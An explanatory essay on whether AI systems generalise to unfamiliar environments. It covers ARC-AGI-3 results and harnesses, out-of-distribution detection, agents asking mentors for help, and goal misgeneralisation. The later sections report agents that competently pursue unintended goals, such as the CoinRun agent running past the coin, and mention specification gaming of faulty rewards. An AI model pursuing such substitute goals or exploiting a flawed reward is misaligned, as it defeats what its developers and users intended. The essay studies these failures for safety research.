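Progress was slow at first. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 then solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It translated some puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize credited the improvement to stronger logical reasoning.

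GPT-6 Astra went further in the same direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they won. This was true of brute-force search programs, but recent frontier models either fail to work out a game's rules or, once they have, play about as efficiently as people.

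### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a game's screen to the model, stores what the model writes and carries out its moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the older parts of a long conversation.

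| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same model, and the adapter provides general features for managing memory, not strategies for these games. The main thing Astra lacked under the Standard harness was therefore a good record of its earlier reasoning, since it could work out the rules once it had one. Both scores are zero-shot in Kirk and colleagues' sense, because the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts within a single game.

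The gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% reflects different harnesses, not progress over time. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, admitting that its own coverage had made the same comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's headline, however, understates the model's role. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI claimed that retained reasoning and compression had tripled Sol's score, but Sol remained far below Astra, so the model matters as well as the harness.

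ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It uses the adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory its maker built for it, which is closer to how customers use the model. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

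Astra could only have scored 99.9% by completing all 55 games. If we treat those games as a random sample of what the same designers might produce, we can be 95% confident that Astra would fail to finish at most about 5% of such games. Low regret in every environment would also require low regret in environments that look nothing like these. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings.

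Other companies soon reached similar scores. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not give the harness for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is consistent with the adapter result, so these figures should not be compared with 62.7%. Several other models still scored far lower. For example, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at static puzzles may not carry over to games the player must explore, although some of the difference could also come from the harness.

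### Writing the rules as a program

People can also build a harness specifically for these games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to design harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University and 0.0% without it. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The harness helped where its strategy happened to suit the game, which is why the foundation keeps such systems off its official leaderboard.

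Zeng and colleagues designed Schema to be more general. It makes the agent write down its understanding of an environment as a program, in four steps:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what the player will see after each action.
2. The harness replays every move so far and reports each prediction that was wrong.
3. The model looks for a plan by running the program, which costs no moves in the real game.
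4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. With the Schema harness, it scored 99.2% and finished all 25 games in 57% of the actions that people needed. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort rose from 62.3% to 96.7% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it.

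They then removed one part of Schema at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| No check during execution | 52.4% |

The theorems about world models do not establish whether a capable agent consults its model before acting. This agent does, and it performs worse when it cannot. In one level, the agent without a program kept reconsidering the same rules and needed 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the complete system. The last row has a similar explanation. Without a check on each move, an agent that had wrongly assumed it could reuse refuelling stations took another 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

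The 99.2% score deserves less weight than an official one, because the public games are easier and anyone designing a harness can study them. The foundation showed this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on these games just by replaying human moves. But Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on two other benchmarks. In MazeBench, where an agent collects gems over tens of thousands of moves, it matched the median of the 50 best human players. Schema is therefore useful beyond ARC-AGI-3, but its designers still chose a method that suits worlds whose rules fit into a short program, which may not be true of a kitchen or a hospital ward.

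### Learning how a world works without a goal

An agent can win a game while misunderstanding most of its rules. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposed WorldTest to test understanding more directly. The agent first explores an environment with no reward or time limit, and can reset it at any time. It then has to complete a task in an altered version of that environment.

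AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and imitations of processes such as plant growth. Each world comes with three tasks:

- in masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options;
- in change detection, one of the rules changes partway through, and the agent has to report when;
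- in planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

While it explores, the agent knows the type of task but not the details. The world's rules are therefore new to it, and so is the later, deliberate change to the situation in which it has to use them. Change detection is itself a small distribution shift.

The team tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3. People did better than the models in every environment and on every type of task. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined the human score. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, while each model had one attempt. On a pass-or-fail task, the human score therefore counts as a pass if about a quarter of the participants passed.

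People and models also behaved differently, which is harder to explain by the choice of percentile. Resets made up about 12.5% of the distinct actions people tried, and waiting without acting another 12.5%. For every model, the two together came to less than 7%, and Claude never used a reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would when changing one thing at a time. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people use resets to test hypotheses, but they have not shown that this causes people's higher scores.

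The models also had trouble revising the rules they had learned. In masked-frame prediction, some identified contradictions between new observations and these rules but still answered according to the old rules. In 2026, Asawa and colleagues found that agents similarly kept mistaken assumptions about a database.

These five models are now old, and their results are weak evidence about current ones. By October 2026, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) described language-model agents as rapidly closing the gap with people on interactive benchmarks. That project asked people to think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3 games and compared them with agents. Both groups often tested hypotheses, but people explored without a particular hypothesis in mind more often than agents did. This complicates the view that people experiment more systematically.

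### Hidden rules in text

The models' early failures on ARC-AGI-3 may have had more to do with reading a grid than with discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) largely removes the visual element by using games made of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. The player has to discover both what actions do and how to win. In one game, the player submits strings and learns whether each obeys a hidden rule, then has to classify new strings, losing a life for every mistake.

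The strongest model in the original tests, from August 2026, won 71.4% of the games overall and 40% of those in the two hardest of the seven tiers. At least one person had solved every game on a first attempt. Zeng and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. With a basic harness, it won 11 games at medium effort, 16 at high effort and 19 at maximum effort. With Schema, it won 19, 20 and all 21 at the same effort levels. At medium effort, Schema also reduced lives lost from 96 to 34, which matters wherever mistakes cause harm.

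The benchmark's designers also made rough text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games. People took fewer steps than AI systems in the original games, but lost this advantage in the text versions. This suggests that some of the difficulty for AI systems lay in visual and spatial reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that perception was not a limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 could solve certain games with a suitable harness. The two findings are compatible, since a harness can make a grid easier to interpret. The text versions are also not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial.

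### Unseen video games and unseen homes

Commercial video games look more like the real world than coloured squares do. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses the company's Gemini model and was trained in a range of three-dimensional games. It processes the screen image, follows instructions in ordinary language and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it in two games it had not been trained on: ASKA, about a Viking settlement, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. According to the company, it completed more tasks in both than the first SIMA had.

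SIMA 2's game training did not include the scenery, objects or menus of those games, but much else was familiar. Players move, look around and gather materials in similar ways across many games. The instructions also told the agent what to achieve, whereas agents in ARC-AGI-3 are not told their goal. Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal about Minecraft as well. These games therefore test SIMA 2's ability to apply known skills in a new setting more than its ability to discover new rules.

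For robots, the clearest evidence comes from π0.5, a model that the company Physical Intelligence described in April 2025. It controls two-armed robots on wheels that put dishes in a sink, make beds and tidy clothes away. The company trained it on recordings from about a hundred homes and other locations, data from other kinds of robot, and pictures and text from the web. It then tested the robots in homes that were not in the training data.

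To find out how much variety was necessary, the company trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations. Performance in new homes improved as the number of locations grew. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. When a robot does as well in a new kitchen as one that has practised there, any remaining failures have causes other than the kitchen being unfamiliar. The researchers still reported some such failures, for example with cabinets that were physically difficult for the robot to open.

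The robot's makers ran these tests themselves, and the homes were new only in some respects. The robot had the same body as in training and did kinds of chores it had practised. Within those limits, the result is an example of what Chollet calls broad generalisation. The tests do not show how the robot would handle a chore or household device unlike any in its training, and a hundred homes are a small sample of the ways people live.

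### Reasoning outside the training data

Robot developers know which homes were in the training data, but it is often unclear what is new to a large language model. One way to avoid this problem is to train a small model from scratch.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a study from Arizona State University, examined chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers trained small networks on strings of letters and two operations. One replaced each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moved every letter to the next position in the string. The networks learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the result of each step.

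The networks got 100% of test problems exactly right when the problems used combinations from training. When the problems combined the same operations in a way missing from the training data, accuracy fell to 0.01%. Strings longer or shorter than those in training also caused failures. The written steps often looked orderly even when the answer was wrong, which could mislead someone who checks the reasoning for signs of competence. A little further training on the new type of problem quickly restored performance.

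The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. One objection is that their networks were tiny and had only seen strings of letters. A network that has only seen four-letter strings has had no chance to learn that length usually doesn't matter, whereas a frontier model has seen thousands of procedures applied to inputs of every length. DiG-bench also tests rules for short strings, and Astra's 19 wins out of 21 would be very hard to explain if large models failed at new combinations as completely as the small ones did.

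The results from the small networks show that a network can reason correctly on familiar problems and still fail completely on closely related ones, but they cannot show where a large model would begin to fail.

### Generalisation or coverage?

A system can do well on a new problem by working out something that its training did not contain, or because its training was so broad that the problem is close to one it has already practised. The score is the same in both cases, but only the first kind of system can be expected to cope when it meets something in the world that its training did not cover.

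The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on similar puzzles inflated scores on its two earlier sets of puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically, and then train a model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this produces millions of puzzles, so a secret test puzzle will probably resemble one of them. Keeping the test secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but doesn't prevent it from training on similar puzzles.

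As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles encode each colour as a number. The model used the correct colour names in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the puzzles nor the code, so it must have learned about the puzzles in training. The test does not show how much this knowledge raised the model's score, or whether Google deliberately trained it on the puzzles.

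ARC-AGI-3 may have the same problem. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was in development after the format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzles called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre, though what Anthropic used can't be determined from his benchmark.

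The dates fit this explanation too. According to Zeng and colleagues, no model whose training data ended before the public release of ARC-AGI-3 had scored above 30% in the basic harness. But later models are also better at mathematics, programming and much else, so we would expect scores to rise after the release under either explanation.

Other evidence suggests that current systems do generalise. With Schema, three models that predate Opus 5 scored between 86% and 99% on the public games, while the same weights scored at most about 20% in the basic harness, so the models already had what they needed to learn the games. *DiG-bench* appeared only about a month before Astra's release, which left OpenAI little time to train on games in that style. Neither point is conclusive, because puzzles about hidden rules are an old genre and a model's training data will have included descriptions of many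 of them.

The two explanations also overlap. Training on thousands of varied games could teach a model how to experiment, record results and revise a guess, and those skills would help with games unlike any of them. To tell whether a model has learned such skills or is only being tested on problems close to its training data, researchers would need to measure how quickly its performance falls as problems become less like that data. In the Arizona State experiment, researchers could measure this exactly because they had written every training example. There is no agreed way to measure how much a problem differs from a frontier model's training data, and broader training makes it harder to find a problem that is certainly very different.

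## Can a system avoid these failures without generalising?

A system may be able to avoid harm without being competent in every environment. It could keep to conditions in which it works, stop when something looks unfamiliar, or ask someone who knows what to do.

### Staying inside an operating domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
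|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives within its operating domain | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives within its operating domain, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

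A Level 4 car has to drive well only in its operating domain, which may specify certain streets, speeds and weather. The makers of a Level 5 car cannot list the environments it will meet, because it has no such limit.

Safety engineers already relax reliability requirements when a system's domain is limited. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains that the car industry's standard rates a fault by how severe the injuries would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily someone could keep control. A life-threatening, uncontrollable fault in a common situation gets the strictest rating, D, which corresponds to about one failure in 100 million hours. If the situation is rare, perhaps because the operator keeps the car away from snow, the rating falls to B, or about one failure in 10 million hours.

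Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate at Level 4, show what a system can achieve in a limited domain. By the end of June 2026 they had covered more than 270 million miles, and the company's analysis includes Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, close to the 92% it reported after 170 million miles and the 94% in Waymo (2026) after 220 million. Another Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

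These are the company's own figures, though Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data. The human benchmark comes from the same areas, so the taxis' advantage does not come simply from avoiding dangerous cities. But Waymo's benchmark excludes motorways, and Quartz reports that analysts object that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison, because the United States has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven.

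The taxis still have to generalise within their domain, since no two trips are the same. The crash totals do not measure how well the taxis handle rare situations, because they include crashes that other drivers caused and do not separate familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones. The totals still show that a system can be much safer than people over a large and varied domain without being a general AI.

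Waymo maps a new city's streets and tests its cars there with people at the wheel before it carries passengers without a driver. Developers thus do much of the work of making the new environment familiar before the system has to drive there alone. Snow is rare in all five areas, so the crash record there is weak evidence about winter driving.

Moving the cars to another country would change the traffic rules as well as the surroundings. In Britain, cars drive on the left, and drivers may not turn at a red light, which is often allowed in the United States. This is concept shift, because the correct action at the same junction is different, and the system could not learn the British rules from more miles in Phoenix. Developers can supply written rules directly, but local habits, such as how drivers give way on narrow streets, are harder to specify and may require local data. A good crash record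 in five American cities is therefore not enough to show that the same system would be safe abroad.

### How a detector scores an input

Conditions can also change inside the domain, for example when a road floods. The system needs to recognise the change in time to stop. An out-of-distribution detector does this by scoring how familiar each input is and rejecting those below a threshold.

One common score is a classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. For example, a detector might reject any image for which a cat-and-dog classifier's confidence is below 0.8. A blurred photograph of a cat gets 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, so the detector rejects a familiar animal. A photograph of an aeroplane gets 0.97 for dog, because it happens to contain a feature that separates dogs from cats, and the detector accepts it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution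 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such methods confuse uncertainty about which familiar class is right with uncertainty about whether any of them is right.

Another score uses distance. Just before its final step, a network turns an image x into a list of features e(x). The detector computes the average features μ_c of each familiar class c, and then

score(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

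where Σ describes how the features vary within the classes. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, with a minus sign so that higher scores mean greater familiarity. A difference counts for less in a direction in which familiar images already vary a lot.

A distance score does not help detect a new object if the network has not learned the features that distinguish it from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the score could detect dogs. The training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the score reached an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. In larger networks, using only the most relevant features raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the features that worked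 best for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

### How much current detectors miss

How well detectors perform depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on networks trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier among these networks.

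| Unfamiliar images | Share missed by the best detector |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection that its makers checked for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, other classes from a larger version of ImageNet | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, close look-alikes | 65.0% |

The researchers picked the best detector separately for each collection, which developers could not do without knowing what their system would encounter. However, Fi-ImageNet-1k is unusually hard because it consists of 655 images that ImageNet's makers had themselves mistaken for familiar objects, such as a freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray.

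False alarms add to the problem. Suppose 1 image in 100 is a look-alike of this kind. Among 10,000 images, the detector catches 35 of the 100 look-alikes and wrongly rejects 495 familiar images, so about 7% of its alarms are correct. A person checking them all may soon stop taking them seriously.

Models that match images to words did somewhat better. The researchers gave these models the names of the familiar classes and about 20 close relatives of each, which a language model had suggested. The detector rejected images that matched the relatives too well. Even the best model missed 51% of the look-alikes. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects instead, it missed only 6%. The model could tell the objects apart when given the right names, but developers cannot name objects they have not anticipated.

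### When detection cannot be learned

Better detectors may reduce these errors, but no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as it receives more of them. The algorithm must do this for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

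There is provably no general way to learn to detect unfamiliar situations when their distribution can overlap with the training distribution. Suppose 4% of a delivery robot's training photographs show wet floors. In one world, unfamiliar situations never involve wet floors, so the robot should accept all such pictures. In another, every unfamiliar situation involves a wet floor, and it may be better to reject them. The training photographs are the same in both worlds, so collecting more of them cannot show which rule is right.

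Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to algorithms that can use any rule and take as many examples as each case requires. It also shows that a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs makes detection learnable. Suppose the robot measures how slippery a floor is on a scale from 0 to 10, and unfamiliar floors always differ from every familiar one by more than 0.5. The robot can then safely accept any reading within 0.5 of one from its training, and ten well-spaced readings cover the whole scale. Without a minimum distance, a reading of 3.15 could be unfamiliar even if 3.1 and 3.2 are both familiar.

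This helps to explain why detectors catch plants more reliably than look-alikes. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can work when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. Developers must therefore assume something about what unfamiliar inputs will be like, as they do when they want a classifier to work in a new environment.

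### Asking a mentor

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation can ask for help instead of stopping. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when this can guarantee safety. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The reward for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm) at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. An agent with a 99.9% chance at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. A low average risk per step is therefore not enough, so the paper requires the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned number of steps T grows.

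They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and chooses the safe action separately in each. The agent can't use an answer from one region to work out the safe action in another, so if it rarely asks, it has to guess in most of them.

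The guarantee needs further assumptions. One is local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a, and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the distance between x and x′ is 0.01, using the mentor's advice from x′ in x changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.001. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so it is useful only if the mentor is nearly always safe.

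Under these assumptions, a fairly simple method works:

1. The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and uses it to propose an action.
2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent acts.
4. Otherwise it asks, follows the mentor's advice and remembers the answer.

Learning keeps the number of wrong proposals small, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

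*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to earning high rewards where mistakes can be irreversible. Its agent avoids the problem of the two identical doors because it can learn which one is safe without opening either. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, and its average reward per step approaches the mentor's.

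How often the agent needs help depends on n, the number of dimensions that describe a situation. In the 2025 version, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

if the range of situations stays the same. The limit on the share of steps with a question therefore falls very slowly when n is large. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and about 4 million times as many with ten. This is a worst-case bound, and an agent with useful training might ask much less. But it gives no reason to expect that an agent in a complicated environment will soon manage alone.

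The method also needs a measure of similarity that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, these spots are not similar in the relevant sense, however alike they look. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs perfect measurements of similarity, which is unrealistic.

### Asking and quitting in practice

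Plaut's team tested asking for help in CoinRun, where the coin stays in the same place throughout training, which leaves the goal ambiguous. With the coin in its usual place, the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting such changes, including one that compares the models in an ensemble, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect.

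Two simple methods did better. In one, the agent asked the mentor for help when it had low confidence in its chosen action. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. The second method tends to bring in the mentor when a level takes a long time, but Plaut points out that it works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong destination were deadly, help might come too late.

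Results were more encouraging for language-model agents. In an experiment Plaut describes, 12 models worked on 144 simulated tasks with software tools, and another model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Instructions on when to quit raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not compare these instructions with a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not account for the whole improvement. It also used only one benchmark.

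### The costs of caution

This benchmark can understate the drawbacks of caution. Suppose an action gains 1 point if it works and loses 20 if it fails, while stopping gains nothing. Stopping is better whenever the chance of failure is above about 4.8%. An agent facing a 5% risk should therefore stop, even though the action would have worked 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a taxi company that doesn't operate in snow protects its passengers from snowy roads but leaves them to find another way home.

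Stopping may also be dangerous. A car cannot safely stop in every lane of a motorway, and a surgical robot cannot safely stop halfway through an operation. Lohn observes that detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes less valuable as automation increases, because there may be nobody ready to take over. Human help can also be too slow, and a change that affects many agents can make them all need it at once. If each answer takes 3 minutes, one person can help 20 agents in an hour, but if all 20 ask together, the last waits 57 minutes for its turn. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and left some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions. The taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some asked remote staff for confirmation, and the surge in requests delayed the replies.

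Sometimes no mentor knows the answer. The first radiologists to see COVID-19 on an X-ray could not have told a classifier what it was. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no safe mentor exists. Plaut also describes a 2026 result, obtained with Liaw, for agents without a mentor. Their agent tries its trained policy only in situations close enough to its training, and gradually learns where that policy works. In situations further from its training, it always uses a fallback. The guarantee assumes that the fallback is always safe, that rewards do not drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, but an open world can violate all three assumptions.

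The requirement of low regret everywhere therefore holds if every avoidable loss counts as a failure, but not if only serious harm does. An agent can avoid harm in a flooded street by recognising the water and stopping, even if it does not know how to drive through it. It still needs to recognise danger in situations its developers never anticipated, and to have a safe action or a competent helper available when it does. This is a weaker requirement than competence everywhere, but current detectors do not meet it across an open world.

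## Would competence in every environment be enough?

An agent can act competently in a new environment while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose every hospital in which the delivery robot trained had its laboratory in the basement, and the robot learned to take blood samples to the basement. In a new hospital with a laboratory on the fourth floor, it finds the lift and steers around patients, but still takes the samples to the basement.

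The argument about general AI requires low regret. If the reward reflects everything people want, the robot has high regret in the new hospital, and an agent with low regret everywhere would by definition deliver the samples correctly. But that condition is stronger than competence, because an agent could know how every hospital works and be able to reach any room, yet still go to the wrong one.

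### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs towards a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

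In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment over 50,000 test levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained program that just kept moving right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

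Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to find out what the agent was heading for. The agent went through it all 114 times it got that far, so it was moving right rather than seeking the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to those values. This part had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

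In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model's goal misgeneralises in a new setting if:

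- the model is capable of achieving the intended goal there;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model is "capable" of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a few more examples, would quickly get it to do the task. Its behaviour is "consistent" with a goal if it looks like a good way of achieving that goal, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or wants anything. The definition assumes that the feedback in training was correct. If the reward was faulty, the problem is specification gaming, in which a system exploits the fault.

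In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, another player often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced that player with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though its inputs included its rewards, which were now negative. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing scores about zero in this environment, so the agent that competently followed the wrong player did much worse than one that did nothing.

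Language models can do this too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns in a sum and then gives the answer. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted two rules, "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask a question before answering".

### When two goals earn the same reward

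In the CoinRun training levels, an agent that pursues the coin and one that runs to the right both earn 10 points every time. Since both goals predict the same rewards, a learner that uses Bayes' rule ends with the odds it started with:

odds after training = odds before training × 1.

The outcome therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, as it does when a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when that goal depends on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

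Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that ignores the coin picks it up by chance in 55% of 2,000 such levels out of 100,000, it would miss 900 coins. At 10 points per coin, it would lose an average of only 0.09 points per level. Such a small loss can be enough to favour the intended goal, but developers have to know to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout any training, such as the absence of a major world war, and that nobody can vary them all.

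*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by regret. An agent that always runs to the right has no regret when the coin is at the right-hand end, but up to 10 points of regret when the coin is elsewhere. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore keep selecting levels with the coin elsewhere until the agent learns to pursue the coin. Developers don't have to identify the misleading feature, but they still need a generator that can produce such levels and a correct reward in each one.

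Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent that could ask a person which goal was right. The agent explored 50 of the altered levels without reward and formed two hypotheses about what had earned points in training. A person could then look at an image for each hypothesis and pick the right one. After more practice based on that single answer, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both possible goals without asking. The agent that asked still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and Armstrong's company, which owns the method, does not disclose how it works.

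### Better knowledge can serve the wrong goal

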